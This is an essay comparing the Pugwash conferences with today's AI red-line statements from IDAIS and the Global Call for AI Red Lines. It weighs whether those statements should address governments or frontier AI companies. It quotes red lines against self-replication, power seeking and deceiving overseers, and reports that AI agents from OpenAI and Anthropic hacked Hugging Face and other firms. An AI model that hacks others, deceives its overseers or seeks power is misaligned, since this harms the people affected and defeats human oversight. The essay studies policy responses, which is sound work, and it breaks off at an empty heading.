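# Scientists' red-line statements on AI when companies, not states, build the systems

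## How Pugwash worked, and the AI statements modelled on it

A red-line statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a public text in which signatories, most of them scientists, name things that an AI system must never do, or that nobody may ever do with one, and ask someone to adopt those limits. A typical red line forbids a system to copy itself without human approval or to help somebody design a biological weapon. Several groups have published such statements since 2023, mostly addressed to governments.

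The method comes from the Cold War. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, agreed in private on what they could, and took the results home to their governments. Those governments owned the nuclear weapons that the scientists wanted to limit. The most capable AI systems belong to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies also employ the people who know most about the systems. Knowing how Pugwash worked helps in judging whether a method of persuading states can still work when companies own the technology.

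### From the Manifesto to the first conference

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to a packed hall in London. Eleven people had signed it, including nine Nobel laureates, one of whom, Albert Einstein, had died that April. The manifesto was a response to the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in 1952. It appealed to the governments of the world to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss the danger.

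Organising that conference took two years. It met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count twenty-two scientists there, four from the Soviet Union. All came as individuals. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped organise the meeting and later ran Pugwash as Secretary General, described them as "representing nobody but ourselves."

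The leaders knew this was partly a fiction. Communist governments chose which of their scientists could attend, briefed them before meetings and questioned them afterwards. Western participants were freer, but officials in Washington and London often regarded them as politically unreliable. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set aside their national loyalties a myth, but one the project needed, because it gave people from hostile countries a reason to meet and to come back after a bad meeting.

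Privacy let participants try out positions without committing their governments to them, since they knew nobody would quote them. It also gave some political protection, because many in the West heard the word "peace" as Soviet propaganda and suspected any East-West meeting of being a communist front. The organisers also wanted to reach ministers and their advisers, who might respond more to a private word from a trusted colleague than to a press conference. A small Continuing Committee therefore chose whom to invite, barred anyone from attributing remarks outside the room, and set aside small rooms at conference venues for unplanned conversations.

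Governments were slow to accept the meetings. Kraft and Sachse treat the Moscow conference of 1960 as a turning point, after which Western governments began to send their own people. Henry Kissinger attended, as did the British adviser Solly Zuckerman and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Diplomats now call this Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks among people who do not speak for their governments but can get a message to them.

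Public texts were a small part of Pugwash's work. One was the Vienna Declaration, six pages on the arms race and the duties of scientists, which the participants issued in 1958. In this report, "the Pugwash model" means the private part of the work, in which scientists from rival countries meet, agree on technical points and carry them to their own governments.

### One case: the test ban of 1963

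The achievement that admirers of Pugwash mention most readily is the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty depended on how one side would know if the other was cheating, a technical question of the kind scientists could hope to settle.

Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect because they throw out radioactive debris, which an aircraft can collect far from the test site. Most of the debris from an underground explosion stays in the rock, so a distant observer has to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In the records of the late 1950s, a small bomb could look much like a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted monitoring stations on Soviet soil and the right to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders saw the inspectors as spies.

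The governments first tried official scientific talks. During disarmament talks in 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed technical discussions as a way of delaying a ban and said that experts could not solve a political problem. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on monitoring before the diplomats began. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then got Khrushchev to agree to a Conference of Experts. It met in Geneva that summer and reviewed the available methods of detecting tests: air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. The scientists attended as official delegates, and Pugwash had no part in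 convening them.

The dispute continued despite their work, and became an argument about how many on-site inspections to allow. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, where the United States had suggested twenty. It withdrew that offer in November 1961, and its negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings.

American experts also disagreed among themselves. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the American bombs, had claimed that some American tests went undetected, and that data from seismic stations thousands of miles away had then disproved the claim. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The Crimson reported that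 this theory had been disproved, but the muffling worked in 1966, when the United States exploded a small device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. Detection was improving, however. New results from an American research programme reached Kennedy in July 1962, and that month his chief negotiator at Geneva, Arthur Dean, remarked that it might become possible to do without international control stations. The administration quickly disowned the remark.

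When Pugwash met in London in September 1962, a group of American and Soviet scientists proposed a compromise based on sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". The host country would install them on its own territory, so no foreign staff would need to live there. The seals would reveal any tampering, and the boxes would go back to an international commission at intervals for checking. Better records from inside the country would leave fewer unexplained tremors, and so fewer reasons to send inspectors. This addressed both governments' objections, since Moscow would have fewer foreigners to worry about and Washington would have data it could trust.

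The idea's path from the conference to the two leaders is harder to establish than its content, but the general routes are clear enough. Kraft and Sachse describe the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee as part of their country's political elite, with direct links to the Kremlin, and Soviet participants reported back after every conference. On the American side, Wiesner had taken part in Pugwash and worked in the White House. The idea had reached Khrushchev by 19 December 1962, when he wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory, together with two or three inspections a year.

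This was a real change, since the Soviet Union had ruled out inspections altogether thirteen months earlier, but it did not go far enough for Washington. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would satisfy the Americans. Dean denied it, and Kennedy asked for eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but the Soviets stayed at three.

In July 1963 the negotiators ended the deadlock by leaving out the hard part, underground tests, which remained legal and went on for decades. The treaty that the American, Soviet and British governments signed on 5 August bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could monitor the others with its own instruments. It therefore needed no black boxes and provides for none. When Pugwash met again that September, in Yugoslavia, with 64 participants from 24 countries,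 one of its five working groups was still studying detection, under the title "The Partial Test-ban, the Problems of Detection, and the Next Steps" (Pugwash, 1963).

### How much of this was Pugwash's doing?

Political scientists have made the most general case for influence. In 1992 Peter Haas described an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share certain values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. He argued that leaders turn to these experts when they face a problem they do not understand, and come to see it partly as the experts do. Emmanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. He argued that the concept of arms control first took shape among American experts and then spread to their Soviet counterparts, and he called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which people made and maintained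 connections.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) added the Soviet side. Because power in Moscow was so concentrated, a scientist the leadership trusted could reach the people who made the decisions. Evangelista called this a paradox of state strength, since one might expect a dictatorship to be harder for an international group of scientists to influence. American scientists could speak freely to many people, but those people did not make the decisions. If this is right, Pugwash was useful partly because it joined two scientific communities with different strengths.

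Historians are more cautious about Pugwash's influence. Kraft and Sachse note that much of the basic story comes from participants or their biographies. The leaders preferred to talk in person and avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, and many government files remain classified. The confidentiality that made the meetings useful therefore also left less evidence of what they achieved. It is also unclear whether a remark at a conference dinner would count as influence if it reached a minister third-hand and later turned up in a speech. Kraft and Sachse leave such questions open and suggest that historians focus less on influence in the narrow sense and study Pugwash as a place where science and politics met.

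That may be good advice for historians, but anyone who wants to copy the method has to care about influence, specifically leverage, the ability to change what an addressee does. Mikhail Gorbachev and the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt both praised Pugwash, and in 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat, but this recognition doesn't establish whether any government acted differently because of it.

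The evidence seems to support a fairly modest claim about Pugwash's influence on the test ban. The black-box idea came out of the Pugwash conference in London and appeared in a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev within about three months. It probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept inspections again. But the Cuban missile crisis fell between the conference and the letter, and would have given him a strong reason to seek an agreement with or without the scientists. There were also other messengers, including the American magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 until the treaty was signed.

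The content of the treaty is a further reason for doubt. In an oral history (ADST, 2016), the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky recalled pressure in 1958 to stop at least the atmospheric tests, with big demonstrations, especially in England. The treaty ended those tests, which spread radioactive fallout. But the governments left out the part of the problem to which the Pugwash scientists had applied their ingenuity. Public fear of fallout seems to explain what the treaty covers at least as well as anything that happened at Pugwash.

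Other cases may be stronger. Kraft and Sachse cite work that credits Pugwash with some influence on the prohibition of chemical and biological weapons, and a study of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty whose author called the scientists "icebreakers". The test ban is still the most instructive case because we can trace a single technical idea from the conference room to the heads of government and see where it stopped.

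### Four conditions

The case also shows what had to be in place for the scientists to get as far as they did. Four things stand out.

1. **The addressee controlled the technology.** Kennedy and Khrushchev could each stop their country's tests by giving an order. Nobody else in either country owned a bomb and might refuse. Their control ended at their borders, though: France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, stayed out of the treaty and was still exploding bombs in the atmosphere in 1974.

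2. **The scientists had privileged expertise**, meaning knowledge that decision-makers need and can get only from a particular group of experts. Both governments employed seismologists, so the Pugwash scientists had no monopoly on the physics. What a government could not get from its own staff was a technical judgement that experts from the other side had already accepted.

3. **They were independent enough to be believed.** The leaders of Pugwash worked hard at this. They tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, and the American group eventually refused Eaton's money, because his friendship with Khrushchev had become an embarrassment. Several of the founders had also challenged their governments' nuclear policies in public well before 1957; the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, for instance, had helped to write the Franck Report, a warning that scientists on the American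 bomb project sent to their government in 1945.

4. **They had a channel to power on each side.** Agreement among the scientists would have been of little use if it had reached only one capital, since neither government was going to give up underground tests alone.

Scientists with more access to government tend to have less independence from it. The Soviet participants could reach the Kremlin because the state had vetted them, which also gave Westerners reason to wonder whose views they were hearing. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were freer to criticise but much further from power, and they often had to rely on better-connected colleagues. Hardly any participants had both full independence and full access. The network combined the two across its members, but this took years of personal acquaintance.

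These conditions come from one organisation, and largely from one episode in its history, so they are closer to a checklist than a theory. A different kind of campaign might not need one of them. But they can be turned into specific questions for the AI scientists who have adopted the method.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Like Pugwash, IDAIS brings together scientists from two rival powers, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

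At their second meeting, the IDAIS participants cited Cold War coordination as a precedent, writing that joint scientific and governmental efforts had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which appeared in the month of the first meeting, drew on research about Track II diplomacy to advise the organisers of such events. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

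The main product of Pugwash was private conversation, and it issued public declarations only occasionally. Each IDAIS meeting, by contrast, ends in a signed public statement, so the series resembles the Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences combined.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In the Oxford statement, the participants called on governments to make developers register their most advanced models and submit to outside audits, and to secure the ability to shut down a dangerous system immediately (IDAIS, 2023). They introduced red lines as a principle but left defining them for later. They wanted developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines (text reproduced in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). They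 also called on developers and government agencies to spend more on safety research.

The lines themselves came in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five of them:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
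- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
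- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

Some of the lines concern what a system does, and others what it is able to do. A developer can break a rule about ability before any harm has happened, so somebody has to test for the ability. The words "unduly" and "substantially" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies the rule. The signatories seem to have seen these problems, because they asked that methods for turning the lines into tests be developed before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

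The signatories directed most of their recommendations at governments. They said states should register models and training runs above certain thresholds, align their national rules, and admit AI products to their markets only from countries whose rules pass an international audit. Developers should have to prove that their systems would stay within the red lines, and they should spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. The signatories asked government funders to commit the same share.

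*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that participants spoke with officials and with the heads of Chinese companies, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. Pugwash had little reason to talk to companies, since no company could have decided to stop a nuclear test. But the Beijing statement still leaves enforcement to states.

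IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, asks states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, to fund independent research into verifying safety claims, and to adopt a framework under which developers must prove to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Former heads of state joined the second half of the meeting to hear the results, which gave the scientists some access to political power, although these listeners no longer held office. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the announcement of the statement, quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had referred to IDAIS statements when making policy. If so, IDAIS has had the kind of influence that Pugwash hoped for. But Zhang co-founded IDAIS, and he named no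 particular law or regulation in that remark.

The fourth meeting, in July 2025, ran alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai and produced the "Shanghai Consensus". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, the signatories called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the text as a call to governments and researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, discussed safety in private with Chinese officials during his visit. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the main conference that humans could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Much as in the Soviet half of Pugwash, the Chinese scientists are close to the leadership, and outsiders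 can reach the leadership through them.

IDAIS met for a fifth time at the Royal Society in London, from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders as participants. The statement, which Tsinghua University (2026) published in Chinese and English, differs in tone from the earlier ones and is much more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. The signatories forecast that within a year, groups or individuals with minimal capacity would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had before, and they thought some damage was already likely.

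The statement's signatories proposed capability thresholds and did not use the words "red line". Once a model reached a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, its developer would have to test it before release and hold it back while others repaired the weaknesses it could exploit. This demand is weaker than a permanent ban because the delays could be temporary, but it is firmer in that the signatories wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds together in a legal compact. They argued that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

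The signatories also gave developers far more to do than before. They said companies should let trusted defenders use a new model early, check the identity of people who want its most dangerous abilities, and watch for misuse. Companies should also work on removing hazardous biological material from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot then be recalled. The list for states is longer, ranging from protecting hospitals and power grids to making the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also wanted governments to be able to test models for biological risk themselves, so that the important judgements are "not left to developers alone".

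Over two and a half years, the participants have asked more and more of companies, and in more practical detail. Most signatories are still researchers who don't work for a frontier AI company. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists university posts for the best-known signatories from the first three meetings, including Yao, Hinton and Bengio.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest red-line statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appeared in September 2025 during the United Nations' annual meeting of world leaders. Three organisations wrote and promoted it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. It owes less to Pugwash than IDAIS does, because it did not come from a closed meeting of scientists from rival countries. Its influence was supposed to come from the number and standing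 of its signatories.

The Call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI and to have it working, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not say exactly what the red lines should be, though the organisers gave examples elsewhere, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Leaving the list open makes the text easier to sign, but it also postpones the argument over wording that the Beijing participants had at least begun. The Call proposes that the agreement build on companies' voluntary promises and enforce them.

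The press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists ten Nobel laureates among the first supporters, including Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. It also lists a former president of the UN General Assembly and public figures such as the actor Stephen Fry. The group is much broader than one a Pugwash committee would have invited, and many of its members have no technical knowledge of AI to offer a government.

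Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders; Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, who was in charge of information security at Anthropic. All four are listed as individuals with their job titles, so their signatures don't bind their companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

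By signing the Global Call, Pachocki asks governments to restrain, among others, the company whose research he leads. Pugwash has no real parallel to signatories like him, because a physicist who signed an appeal to his government in the 1950s was asking the owner of the weapons to restrain itself.

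## The view that governments are still the right audience

Whatever Pachocki's own reasons were, someone who works for a frontier AI company can have a good reason to want a government to restrain it, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Supporters of addressing governments start from this problem. They add that only a state can make all the companies in its territory slow down at once and check that they have done so, and that states have the legal power to do this. If they are right, scientists who persuade a government don't need to persuade the companies separately.

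### Why each company keeps racing

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose between racing ahead and slowing down to do more safety work. For each outcome, the table gives both companies an invented score that reflects profits and the risk of a disaster. A's score comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing, because it can take B's customers. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow down doesn't solve it, since each company would still gain by breaking its promise.

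If a government imposes a 2-point fine on any company that races, racing scores 2 if the other company slows down and −1 if the other company also races. Slowing down still scores 3 and 0, so both companies slow down and neither is fined.

The fine works only if the government can tell who is racing. A company gains 1 point by racing in this example, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 1. If inspectors would miss half of all violations, a fine of 2 is no longer enough. The rule must also cover both companies. If it binds only A, A scores 0 and B scores 4, which leaves A worse off than if both raced. A would have good reason to oppose that rule and support one that also covered B.

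Companies might escape the dilemma without a government if they faced the same choice again and again. Each could slow down for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other has raced. A company that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With these scores, cheating leaves a company worse off if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But each company has to see what the other is doing, which is hard when training happens inside a private data centre. There also have to be later rounds, because a company that expects the first highly capable system to settle the race for good has little to fear from retaliation.

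The example assumes that both companies prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A company that expected to win, or thought the danger small, might not, and would then oppose the rule. Some evidence suggests that at least one company wants a rule of this kind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Such statements are easy to make, but the company made this one on the day the government blocked two of Anthropic's products.

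### How the Venice framework would bind developers

The IDAIS statement from Venice sets out the most developed plan for such a rule. Under its Safety Assurance Framework, developers would answer to their national authorities.

Each of the Beijing red lines would have an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model might be getting close to crossing the line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, which IDAIS defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Before release, outside auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. The state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. Monitoring would continue after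 release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if anyone ran it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

An international body would bring the national authorities together, make sure each country adopted minimum standards and, in time, check that the country enforced them. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. In the example's terms, each state would impose the fine on its own companies, and the threat of losing foreign markets would give states a similar reason to comply.

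The standard of proof is very high. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist, and that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model. An authority applying the framework strictly might therefore have to reject every model above the thresholds, which would come close to a ban.

### Few companies and fewer chipmakers

A state can bind the companies only if it knows who they are and can see what they are doing. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this is easier for AI than it was for nuclear technology. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, so governments need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while Belfield counts between 6 and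 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control.

This concentration lets governments withhold chips. Under Belfield's plan, a company that refused oversight could not acquire enough of them for a frontier training run. Companies would at first notify the government before a large run, and might later need its approval. Auditors could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The check would not reveal what the chip was computing. States could extend the scheme abroad by agreeing to sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate their own developers.

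Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. He writes that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. More companies could then reach the frontier, and some of their training runs would fall below any threshold based on computing power.

Open-weight models are a further difficulty, because chip controls do little about a model that a developer has already published. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House left open models out of its framework for frontier AI, which relies on developers' cooperation and was never likely to reach Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has also left the US federal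 government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

### What governments did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out strong controls. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

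Ten days later, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

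The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs an export licence for anything that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but never to bar all foreigners from using a commercial AI model.

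OpenAI was next. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the executive order says. The centre is on the American left, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also called the result "a licensing system in disguise", and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by late June.

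Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

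These events are good evidence that a government can have leverage over a frontier AI company. The US government wanted two models withdrawn, and Anthropic withdrew them the same day. But the directive governed who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. Some of the Beijing red lines, such as the one on systems that improve themselves, could be crossed inside a company long before it releases anything. The president's legal position is also weaker than the June events suggest. According to an article in Just Security on the executive order, courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. Congress could pass such a statute, so the claim that states have the legal power is safer for legislatures than for presidents acting alone.

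The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the powers of the European Commission's AI Office are meant to escalate. The office can first demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market. If the developer offers its own commitments in talks with the office, the Commission can make them legally binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

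The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Their first test arose after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. The agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was looking into both companies and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to such cases. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has thus shown that it can make the companies answer questions, but it has yet to use its stronger powers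 on them.

China has more ways to direct its companies than either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists model registration, cybersecurity reviews, allocation of computing power and informal guidance from officials. Together, the three governments could reach nearly every company that now trains frontier models.

### Will governments use the power, and for what?

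A government that has the power to regulate AI may not want to. The Trump administration came into office promising not to hinder the AI industry and rescinded the requirements its predecessor had introduced. Scientists who address only governments could spend years petitioning officials who have already refused.

The reply is that governments can change course very quickly when a danger becomes concrete. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how the administration ended up shaping the industry case by case while still opposing regulation in principle. It changed its behaviour because companies provided evidence that models had become very good at hacking. The process behind the executive order began after Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, and, according to public reports that The Cairo Review cites, Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the weakness in Fable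 5. These events are stronger evidence that governments can act than that red-line statements prompt them to. Scientists may still be useful in such a crisis if they have a plan ready, since officials seem to have improvised theirs in June.

The second worry is that governments depend on the companies for their knowledge. The June directive gives some reason to take this seriously. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government never published its own. But the Cato Institute also noted that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said the government had not hired the experts it needed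 and called its system for approving models "almost vibes-based". In Brussels, Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation that the EU raise its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

Supporters can answer that a state doesn't have to know as much as a company if it can make the company explain itself. The Venice framework puts the burden of proof on the developer, and under the AI Act a company can be fined just for refusing to hand over information. European law also gives outside scientists a formal role. A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a serious risk, and the office can appoint experts from the panel to examine a model. This gives scientists more direct access to those in power than Pugwash had in the West. These arrangements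 only partly meet the objection, because someone on the government's side still has to recognise a bad safety case. Hiring more people would help, and governments could do that fairly soon if they chose to.

The hardest objection, I would have thought for any supporter of this view, is that governments may use their power to speed AI up.

In the June order, Trump named American "global AI dominance" among his aims and said he wanted the best technology deployed rapidly. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In a dispute in early 2026, a company defended red lines against the state. The Review reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon pushed back.

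Governments in the Cold War had much the same motives. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both enlarging their arsenals while they negotiated over tests, and each accepted a limit because it bound the other side too. The two-company example also applies to governments, with the United States and China in place of A and B. No higher authority can fine a state, so an agreement would have to rest on verification and on each side's ability to retaliate. Scientists from rival countries can help most with verification, because they can work out together what each side would need to see. There is some interest in such an agreement even within the industry, where Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. But the reply succeeds only if both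 governments come to fear the race more than losing it, and neither clearly does yet.

### Would nationalisation restore the Pugwash conditions?

If the problem is that companies own the technology, a government could take them over. Private companies also helped make the American atomic bomb. DuPont built the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for it, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the federal government owned the plants and what they produced, and was the contractors' only customer for this work. Frontier AI companies own their models and sell access to the public, so they could continue even if the government stopped buying.

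The Cairo Review considers a sudden US government takeover of AI companies unlikely and expects control to grow in stages. The government would first gain the right to see what companies are building, then a say over who may use it, and then the companies would work closely with the military and intelligence services. Nationalisation would come only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened, and it would raise difficult questions about compensation and the constitution. China could take over a company more easily but has less reason to, since it can already steer its companies and might drive away their best researchers by owning them.

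Nationalisation would restore the first of the four conditions behind Pugwash's work on the test ban, because the government that scientists were addressing would again control the technology within its borders. It would probably weaken the others. Researchers who now work for companies would become government employees or contractors, many of them with security clearances, and would find it harder to speak in public or meet Chinese colleagues. Outside scientists would know even less about the most capable systems. The experts with the best access to the leadership would also depend on it for their jobs, as the Soviet participants in Pugwash did. And a government that had taken over the companies to beat a rival would be unlikely to heed a request to slow down.

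A government can also get much of the control without owning the systems. The US government owned no part of Anthropic's models when it had them withdrawn, and a law covering training as well as release would give it most of the control that the test-ban negotiators had. Regulation therefore looks like the better way to restore the first condition, provided that legislators pass such a law.

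## The view that companies must be addressed directly

Until legislators pass such a law, the companies make most of the important decisions. A frontier AI company chooses when to start training a model, which dangers to test for, how its own staff may use the model and when to sell it. A scientist who wants a red line to hold during training therefore has good reason to address it to the people who run the training.

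Companies can also move faster than states. The test ban came eight years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticises the slowness of politics in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

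Some governments also refuse to act. Trump promised on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his vice president, the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On this view, American scientists who get that answer can appeal only to the companies. That overstates it, since a US refusal doesn't bind the EU or China. But the leading Western companies are American, and the European Commission has yet to use its stronger powers on any of them.

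### The White House accord

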